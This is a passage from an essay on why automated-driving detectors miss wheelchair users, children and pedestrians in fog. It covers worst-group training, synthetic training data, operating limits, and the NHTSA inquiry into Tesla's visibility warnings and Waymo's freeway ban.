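where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer and γ is a number the developer picks, often 2. Ordinary training uses −ln p alone. With γ = 2, the extra factor cuts the loss on an easy example (p = 0.9) to a hundredth, but leaves 81% of the loss on a hard one (p = 0.1). The hard example used to count 22 times as much as the easy one, and now counts about 1,800 times as much.

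Focal loss needs no group labels, but it may not help the group the developer has in mind, because hard examples also include mislabelled images and people almost hidden by fog. In Ni and colleagues' test, the change raised average precision across all classes from 88.7% to 89.1%, which doesn't show whether detection of wheelchair users improved.

### Training for the worst-served group

A more direct method changes the goal of training. Let θ stand for the network's adjustable numbers, L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g, and s_g for that group's share of the training examples. Ordinary training looks for

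min over θ of Σ s_g × L_g(θ)

which is the lowest average loss over all examples. Worst-group training looks for

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

which is the lowest possible loss for whichever group does worst. A group's size no longer matters. In practice, the algorithm keeps checking which group has the highest loss and gives it more weight in the next round.

The cost to everyone else can be high. Here are three invented detectors that a developer could get from the same data, with miss rates standing in for losses:

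| Detector | Wheelchair users missed (3% of pedestrians) | Others missed (97%) | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4% | 4.8% |
| B | 12% | 5% | 5.2% |
| C | 9% | 9% | 9.0% |

Ordinary training leads to A, and worst-group training leads to C. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, C misses 9 fewer wheelchair users than B but 388 more other pedestrians, a trade-off that is hard to defend. B seems the best choice. A developer could get it by minimising the average with a fixed extra weight on wheelchair users, anywhere between about 2 and 43.

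In practice, the loss in overall accuracy can be much smaller. In a common test outside driving, software has to decide whether the person in a celebrity portrait is blond. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), software trained the ordinary way was right 95.6% of the time overall but only 47.2% of the time in the worst group. Worst-group training raised the lowest group accuracy to 88.9%, while overall accuracy fell to 92.9%.

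The method can fail with large networks, because they can fit their training images almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the algorithm has nothing left to correct, even if the network still fails on new images of wheelchair users. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on large networks in 2019 and found that they also had to restrict how closely the network fitted its training data.

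Prioritizing the worst group also fails when physical conditions limit how well any detector can do on that group. If no detector can find more than 60% of the people in thick fog, that group stays the worst whatever the network learns, and training neglects a group whose 35% miss rate could be halved. Developers can avoid this by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss that a detector trained for that group alone can reach.

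### Synthetic wheelchair users

Computer-generated images come with exact labels because the software that draws a person also sets her position. In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) used a game engine to place human figures in wheelchairs in front of varied backgrounds. They took the figures' movements from motion-capture recordings or from a model that turns text into motion, and asked 13 wheelchair users how easy and how common each movement was. A desktop computer produced 70,000 images in about 12 hours.

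They then trained an existing detector further on these images and tested it on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users from YouTube videos. As a control, they trained another copy on images of synthetic people without wheelchairs. The table shows average precision, and its first row averages over several overlap requirements.

| | Original detector | With synthetic able-bodied people | With synthetic wheelchair users |
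|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 35.2% | 31.0% | 69.5% |
| Boxes must overlap by half | 71.5% | 63.6% | 90.8% |
| Boxes must overlap by three quarters | 28.5% | 25.1% | 82.8% |
| Medium-sized people in the image | 3.2% | 6.3% | 59.8% |
| Small people in the image | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |

In the control, adding synthetic people in general made the detector slightly worse, so the improvement must have come from the wheelchairs and seated postures. Much of the improvement was in how accurately the detector drew boxes, since the original detector already did fairly well under a looser accuracy requirement. The detector was still nearly useless for the smallest people in the images, the group most like a distant pedestrian.

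The task is also easier than driving, since the videos show activities such as basketball and dancing. Still, a company that knows its cars fail to detect wheelchair users would find it hard to argue that a night of computing and some retraining was an unreasonable precaution.

Simulation can also supply test images. If a test set is labeled by group and condition, a tester can calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users at dusk, for example, as long as nobody trains on it. Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues (2025) built *DiverSim*, a simulator that labels every pedestrian by age, gender, ethnicity and mobility aid. They generated 1,000 images of a crossing in sunshine and ran a small standard detector on them without retraining it. The detector missed 49% of wheelchair users and 29% of people with no aid. It missed between 26% and 31% of people with canes, walking sticks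 or crutches, so its miss rate for standing pedestrians was about the same with or without an aid.

This test at least measures a gap for wheelchair users, which the audits of real street images do not. The gap may not carry over to real streets. The wheelchair users all move with one home-made animation, and the detector may have missed them because they looked artificial. The test also counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by at least half, so a detected person could count as missed if one box included the chair and the other did not.

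### Generated weather and rare events

Newer methods use a neural network to generate video of traffic. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project of the chipmaker NVIDIA, starts with a real clip with labelled lanes and vehicles and reduces it to an outline of those labels. A language model rewrites the clip's description with different weather or light, and a video model fills in the outline to match. The original labels still fit because the lanes and vehicles stay in the same place. Another model checks for visible errors, and the researchers discarded about 3% of the clips.

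They trained a camera-based detector on real clips alone, and then on equal numbers of real and generated clips. These are its average precision scores on real test clips, with some tolerance for errors in distance:

| Test clips | 2,000 real clips | Generated clips added | 20,000 real clips | Generated clips added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.9 | 33.7 | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Rain | 28.0 | 32.3 | 43.2 | 46.8 |
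| Fog | 26.5 | 30.8 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| Night | 28.5 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 47.8 |

Adding the generated clips raised every score but hardly changed the detector's disadvantage in fog. With the smaller set of real clips, the gap between its overall score and its fog score narrowed from 3.4 to 2.9 points. With the larger set, the gap widened from 4.1 to 4.7 points. Using ten times as much real data raised the fog score far more than adding the generated clips did.

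For a related task, finding lane lines, Ren and colleagues also tried simple image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness. In fog, the score rose from 52.4 with real clips alone to 55.1 with filtered clips and 57.2 with generated ones. The simple filter therefore produced more than half of the gain seen with generated clips.

Some of these gains may just reflect longer training. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier studies had trained networks on generated data and then on real data, for twice as long in total as the network used for comparison. When Zeng and colleagues trained a network for the doubled time on real data alone, it scored 38.4, while five earlier methods that added generated data had scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

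Their own method inserts three-dimensional objects into real footage, and a video model then adds the shadows and reflections. With only 420 edited samples added to 28,130 real ones, and with larger images than in the earlier comparison, average precision changed as follows:

| Training length | Real data only | Objects simply pasted in | Objects blended in by the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
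| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

The gain falls from 4.6 points to 1.4 as training gets longer. At this image size, most of it came from buses, lorries and construction vehicles, so it is weak evidence of a benefit for pedestrians. Objects inserted on the left also helped slightly more than objects on the right. Zeng and colleagues suspect this is because most vehicles in the dataset are on the left. If so, a standard test set will understate the benefit of examples that a developer adds for rare situations, because it contains so few of those situations.

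Testing on the rare objects themselves avoids that problem. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports adding about 40,000 synthetic A-frame signs and 20,000 warning tripods to a real dataset. On those rare categories, average precision rose by 3.5% and average recall by 4.0%, so the detector missed fewer of these objects.

Two papers from 2026 describe stranger generated scenes. *Cosmos 3* describes simulated clips of emergency vehicles, poor visibility and pedestrians who cross along unusual paths, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model* shows tigers and horses on the road. The Xiaomi model gets very good scores for how closely its videos resemble real ones, but those scores don't measure whether training on the videos helps a detector find a horse. Zeng and colleagues' results are a reason to test the detector as well.

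### Does unbalanced data cause unequal detection?

People often assume that detectors miss a group because the training data contain too few of its members. Few studies of driving have tested this by changing the balance of the data, retraining the detector and measuring the gap between groups again.

Huang and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that diverse data helps, at least for wheelchair users. Zhang and colleagues' bicycle experiment also supports this, since extra weight on half-hidden bicycles helped more than extra weight on all bicycles. Wilson and colleagues reported that extra weight on darker-skinned pedestrians partly reduced the difference they had found, but their test set was small, so this result is uncertain too.

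Outside driving, *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares networks that classify faces as male or female. The one trained on a balanced set of faces recognised 63.2% of women in their sixties as women, up from 57.9% for a network trained on an earlier dataset that was meant to be diverse. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower. It still misclassified more than a third of these women, so too few examples cannot be the only problem.

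There is also evidence that diverse data is not always enough. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent ones, although straight arms were the more common posture. In Ren and colleagues' tests, adding foggy clips raised the fog score but did not close the gap. Children may also remain harder to detect than adults because they are smaller, however many of them the training set contains.

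Scarce training data probably explains a large part of the detection gap for wheelchair users, whose outline differs from anything the detector has learned, and a smaller part of the gap for children, who look like small adults. Nobody seems to have tested the guess about children by adding images of children to a driving dataset and measuring their miss rate again.

### What more data can't repair

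Suppose fog or darkness makes the image of an empty road identical to the image of the same road with a person on it. If a person is there in 1 of every 1,000 such images, the best score any network can give is 0.001, far below any usable threshold. More examples only make the network's estimate of that figure more precise.

Generated fog may do some harm. The labels come from the original clip, so a car that the fog hides completely still has a box around it, and training on enough of these boxes could lead a detector to mark cars where none is visible. Another sensor would help more. Ni and colleagues' cameras detect heat from the body itself, so they don't need headlights, although their images are only 640 by 512 pixels.

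Simulated images can also leave out the feature that matters, and it isn't always easy to say what that is. More realistic images don't always give better results. Huang and colleagues' detector scored 64.4% when they used photographs of real places as backgrounds, against 68.7% with simple textures. Runway detectors trained on images from one flight simulator did poorly on images from other sources. The WheelPose figures all have four limbs, and their legs stay attached to the chair and move only slightly, so they don't represent people like the woman in Moura's example, who pushes herself backwards with her feet. All 13 people who judged the movements had spinal cord injuries, so they may not have noticed that anything was missing.

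Developers also have to decide which groups to balance. Three age bands, two genders, six skin types, five mobility aids, four kinds of weather and three light levels make 2,160 combinations. Testing each with 300 people would take 648,000 encounters and still leave out other factors, such as whether a person is carrying an umbrella.

The size of a measured gap depends on how people are grouped. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that when the researchers sorted patients into six skin-tone groups instead of three, the accuracy gap grew from 8.1 points to 11.2 for one network and from 5.1 to 11.5 for another, although the networks hadn't changed. Broad groups may have hidden a real difference, but smaller groups also produce larger gaps by chance. It makes sense to start with traits that plausibly change what the sensor receives, such as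 height, posture and outline, and to divide further only when a new set of images confirms the difference.

### When retraining breaks something

Retraining changes the whole network, so fixing one failure can cause another. For example, in a test with 10,000 pedestrians, the old detector might miss 500 and the new one 400, but 150 of those 400 may be people whom the old detector found. This hardly matters if the 150 are spread across many kinds of pedestrians, but if most of them are people with pushchairs, the update has created a new blind spot while improving the average.

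In the experiments above, adding synthetic data made some results worse. After training on synthetic wheelchair users, the WheelPose network located ankles correctly 76% more often but hips 19% less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the wheelchair hiding the hips. They tested only on images of wheelchair users, so the results don't show whether the network got worse at finding people on foot. With six cameras, Ren and colleagues' fog score rose from 32.0 to 32.8 when they added half as many generated clips as real ones, but fell to 31.7 when they used equal numbers of each.

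The best-known example on the road is the Waymo update behind the school-bus recall, though it changed prediction software, not a detector. A developer can guard against such setbacks by keeping a separate test for every blind spot it has repaired, and by comparing the old and new detectors person by person as well as on average. It must then decide how much loss to accept. Allowing no loss in any group would block nearly every update, because with hundreds of groups a few will always score lower by chance, while checking only the average would allow the update that made detection of pushchairs worse. A reasonable compromise is to limit the loss for each group, with a wider limit for groups with few test images. The smallest groups then get the weakest protection unless the developer collects more images of them for both testing and training.

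## Operating limits as a remedy

A company can also keep its vehicles away from the conditions that cause a blind spot instead of repairing it. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it should work. An ODD might cover mapped city streets at up to 70 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow.

Unlike retraining, an operating limit works even if nobody knows why the system fails. Waymo's recall report on motorway construction zones left open whether its cars had failed to recognise the zones or had recognised them and driven in anyway, but keeping the cars off motorways prevents both failures.

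### From a written limit to a stopped car

The company first has to state the limit in terms that someone can check, such as "visibility of at least 200 metres" instead of "no heavy fog". The system then has to detect that it has left those conditions or, preferably, that it is about to. It has to warn the driver and hand over control, or respond by itself if there is no driver. Finally, the vehicle has to end up somewhere safe. If a company writes a limit into the manual but lets the system run outside it, the limit mainly shifts the blame to the driver.

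These steps take time. Suppose a car with supervised driver assistance enters a fog bank at 100 km/h on a wet road, and a lorry has stopped 200 metres into the fog. The system takes 2 seconds to recognise the fog and warn the driver, who takes another 2.5 seconds to start braking (both times are invented). The car has then covered 125 metres and needs another 160 to stop, according to Vassilev and colleagues' formula, so it hits the lorry at about 73 km/h. To avoid the crash, the system would have had to recognise the fog about 85 metres before the car reached it.

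Stopping can also be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance switched on were standing still in live traffic lanes. Tesla blacked out the reasons in the public reports, so nobody outside the company can tell whether poor visibility contributed to either stop. If a car loses its view in fog on a motorway, it may hit something if it keeps driving, and other drivers who can't see it may hit it if it stops in its lane. Pulling over is better than either, but the car has to find the hard shoulder in the same fog. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it has to carry enough fuel or battery charge to land somewhere else.

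### How a system can tell that its view is poor

A detector outputs the same empty list whether the road is clear and empty or fog prevents it from detecting anyone. Its confidence scores don't distinguish the two cases, because it scores only the objects it finds. The system therefore needs a separate monitor that estimates how well the sensors are working.

The monitor can check whether the camera finds objects that the map says should be there. If the map shows a lamp post every 40 metres and the camera finds only the next two, visibility is probably not much more than 100 metres. The monitor can also compare sensors. If the radar registers a car ahead where the camera shows nothing, that is good evidence that something is wrong with the camera's view. A car with only cameras has to judge visibility from the images themselves. That may work for thick fog, which makes the whole picture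 pale, but low sun can blot out the patch of road that contains a pedestrian and leave the rest of the image sharp.

For some limits, the car doesn't have to judge its own view:

| Limit | How the car can tell | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No motorways | Map and position | Rarely |
| No driving into low sun | Clock, date and direction of the road | A dirty windscreen spreads the glare |
| No snow or widespread fog | Forecasts, weather stations and other cars | The fog covers only a few hundred metres |
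| No closed lanes | Signs, cones and notices from road authorities | Workers closed the lane an hour ago |
| No streets with wheelchair users | Only by detecting them | Whenever the detector misses them |

A company can reliably enforce the limits at the top of the table, but they exclude more driving than necessary. A ban on motorways, for example, rules out many kilometres of open road to avoid a few closed lanes.

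### What a fog monitor can achieve

If a fleet does 2% of its driving in fog and the rest in clear weather, and fog makes each kilometre 50 times as risky, then fog accounts for about half of the fleet's total risk. If driving the same distance entirely in clear weather would carry 1 unit of risk, the 98% driven in clear weather contributes 0.98 units and the 2% driven in fog contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit.

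If a monitor then prevents 80% of the driving in fog, the remaining fog driving is 0.4% of the original total and contributes 0.20 units of risk, so the total risk drops to 1.18. The fleet eliminates 40% of its risk by giving up 1.6% of its driving, which looks like an excellent tradeoff. This result depends on some assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Case | Total risk | Driving given up |
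|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1.98 | None |
| Monitor prevents 80% of fog driving | 1.18 | 1.6% |
| It also stops 1% of clear driving by mistake | 1.17 | 2.6% |
| Passengers drive themselves through the fog instead | 1.34 | 1.6% |
| Monitor misses all the densest fog | 1.66 | 1.6% |

Clear weather is so common that even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 38% of the driving the fleet gives up is in clear air. Passengers would notice the lost service and the company would notice the lost revenue, so the company would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

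The fourth case assumes that a human driver in fog has 10 times the usual risk, so some of the risk moves to another vehicle. If the passengers stay at home instead, that risk disappears, but they lose the benefit of the trip.

The last case matters most, because two monitors that each prevent 80% of fog driving can leave very different levels of risk. Suppose a tenth of the fog driving is in dense fog with 320 times the usual risk and the rest carries 20 times, for an average of 50. A monitor that catches all the dense fog lowers the total to 1.06, while one that misses all of it lowers the total only to 1.66. A company that reports how often its monitor works should therefore also report the conditions in which it fails.

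### Tesla's visibility warnings

The best-documented dispute over such a monitor concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes an inquiry that NHTSA opened in October 2024 into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

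On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one. Its opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists six more incidents for review. The alleged fault had become more specific, changing from a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility in 2024 to a failure to detect it and warn the driver in 2026.

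Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, this software either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software that checked the cameras' view and the software that detected vehicles had failed together, as one would expect if both depended on the same cameras.

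Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The update would apparently not have changed the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the agency suspects there were more.

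On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, NHTSA asks for the time between each step of a handover, from when an obstruction comes into view to when FSD switches off. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all. Tesla can answer that last question only if it has checked the monitor against another source, such as radar or people who looked at the recordings.

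NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A driver who is looking away won't notice a silent alert, though a quieter one could make sense if the old one went off too often. The agency requested counts of the monitor's misses and false alarms, and asked about any trade-off between them when Tesla reduced unnecessary braking.

Tesla's main defence is that FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). This has some force because a driver can usually see fog through the windscreen, but she can't see what the cameras record. Her sun visor may protect her from glare that blinds a camera, and she won't notice condensation inside a camera's housing. Tesla's advertising also weakens the defence, because a driver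 who believes it has no reason to watch for conditions that FSD can't handle. NHTSA quotes the company's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions".

Musk has also defended the removal of radar. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the combined picture worse. A poor sensor can worsen the results from a good one, but in Park and colleagues' tests, giving the poor sensor less weight recovered most of the loss. Musk's argument may therefore be a stronger case for better sensor fusion than for removing radar.

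NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches cases that cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title. If the guess is right, Tesla knew of the weakness, and the duties that came with that knowledge would be hard to dispute.

Tesla has kept changing the system. In 2025 it presented a new way of processing camera data as a fix for glare, and it promises better understanding of "rare and low-visibility scenarios" in release notes copied in Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)*. A Tesla patent described in Tesletter's *Issue 411* covers software that detects whether rain, fog or condensation is blocking a camera and switches on the wipers, lights or defogger. These changes could all help, but the patent and release notes contain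 no miss rates.

Nine crashes don't give a crash rate either. NHTSA has asked how far Teslas drive each month with FSD on, but that figure won't show how much of the driving was in fog or glare. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a page of safety evidence, that lighting may influence when drivers choose to use FSD, which could skew comparisons with manual driving. The company partly addressed this with tests on fixed routes in six European cities and separated the results by weather and time of day.

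Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA. Neither its answer nor a decision by the agency appears to be public. NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule, the agency would finish this one by September 2027, and could then close the case or press for a recall.

### Waymo's floods and closed lanes

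Waymo repeatedly restricted its cars in 2026, mostly by limiting where they could drive. After the recall over flooded roads, it limited where they could go while it worked on a repair, as Rivers notes. In May it stopped carrying passengers on motorways because its cars had driven into construction zones. The following month it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, including some in which cars had passed signs announcing a closed ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo resumed motorway service later in the year.

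The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo counted eight more incidents involving closed lanes, and another three followed on 9 November, Rivers reports. None led to a collision or an injury. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two cases the California Department of Motor Vehicles cited. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

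On 11 November, the department changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation on the state's motorways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* when the order became public six days later. The order applied only in California, but Waymo then withdrew from motorways everywhere, which affected Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami, Austin and the Bay Area. The recall of 4,488 vehicles came after the ban, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off motorways.

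Potter reports that a Waymo spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company also points to its low rate of serious crashes. That record is strong evidence about Waymo's driving in general, but we can infer little from it about roadworkers, who make up a tiny share of the people its cars pass. Eleven incidents in 40 days is also too many to call isolated. The department was right not to wait until a car hit someone.

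Waymo needed to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but the cars couldn't apply that limit because they didn't reliably recognise or respect closures. A ban on motorways is much broader, but a car can follow it with a map. The ban also moves trips from motorways onto streets with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's record on such streets is good, so the extra risk is probably small, but it falls on people who were not exposed to it before.

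The May withdrawal presumably protected roadworkers while it lasted; the failure was the decision to lift it. California now wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return, and it has set no date. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every three and a half days. As a rough guide, under the 3/n rule Waymo would need about 109 days without an incident, at the same volume of motorway driving, to show with 95% confidence that a repair had cut that rate to a tenth. Its tests with a specialist behind the wheel will probably cover fewer kilometres a day and so take longer. Staged closures on a test track could shorten this if they resemble the ones road crews set up.

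### Two sets of limits in aircraft

Carmakers use "operational design domain" to mean the operating conditions of the whole vehicle. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls the whole system's operating conditions its "operational domain" and reserves "operational design domain" for the part that contains the trained network, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The latter has to be described in more detail because developers use it to choose training data, to check that the data cover the full range of inputs the network will receive, and to decide what should happen when an input falls outside that range.

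For example, suppose a camera-based landing system has an operational domain of daylight approaches with a visibility of at least 5 kilometres. The network receives only pixels, so its own domain has to specify how much contrast a runway must retain. At the minimum visibility, a runway 6 kilometres away keeps about 3% of its contrast. If every runway in the training images kept at least 10%, the network would be outside its domain until the aircraft was about 3.8 kilometres from the runway. The aircraft as a whole could still be within its limits if satellite positioning guided it until then. A developer who defined a single set of limits for both the aircraft and the network could easily overlook that gap.

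Many airports measure visibility beside the runway with ground instruments, and airline pilots are not allowed to complete an approach if the reading is below a published minimum. A landing system could use the same reading, so that it doesn't rely only on its own view to judge visibility. It would still need to check for a dirty lens, and a small airfield may have no instruments.

These ideas are not yet binding rules. EASA describes its guidance as a first set of objectives, not "definitive or detailed guidance", and plans to base formal rules on it later. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA intends to extend it to more autonomous ones. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for systems of this kind, and that they expected the first industry standards for such a process that year. EASA also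 doesn't prescribe methods for meeting its objectives. Werner and colleagues propose a method and tried it on a collision-avoidance system, but they say it meets only some of the objectives.

### Who loses the service

Operating limits protect people by withholding service, and the loss can be distributed as unevenly as the risk. A driverless taxi that does not run in snow is of little use in a town with four months of winter. It is also unavailable on the days when a wheelchair user finds it hardest to reach a bus stop. If a company avoids unlit roads, residents of neighbourhoods with broken street lamps lose the service.

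Such gaps also have commercial causes. Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter. A taxi company would probably start in big cities even with perfect sensors, because that is where the customers are. Better sensing would still remove one reason for not serving people elsewhere.

Losing a taxi ride is usually a much smaller harm than being run over, so I would not call a safety limit unfair just because it leaves some places with less service.

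The unfairness is clearer when cars pass through a district without serving it. A company might refuse to pick anyone up on unlit streets but let its cars use them as a short cut. The residents would bear the risk without the benefit, which fails Hansson's test of a fair exchange. Any limit on a company's service should therefore also apply to its cars when they are passing through. A city could also require the company to send a car with a human driver when the weather is unsuitable for a driverless one, at least for passengers who have no other way to travel.

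Limits on weather or location do not remove the risk to people whom the software detects poorly wherever they are. No map shows where wheelchair users will be, and a monitor to detect them would need the ability that the detector lacks. Children are slightly more predictable, since a car can avoid streets near schools at the start and end of the school day, but they also walk to shops and play outside their homes.

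A cap on speed is the one operating limit that helps these groups everywhere, because it applies before the car has detected anyone. In the earlier example of a child on a wet road, the car could stop in time if it were travelling at 31 km/h instead of 48. Over 5 kilometres without stops, the lower speed adds about three and a half minutes. That delay falls on the passengers, who are also the people who benefit from the trip.
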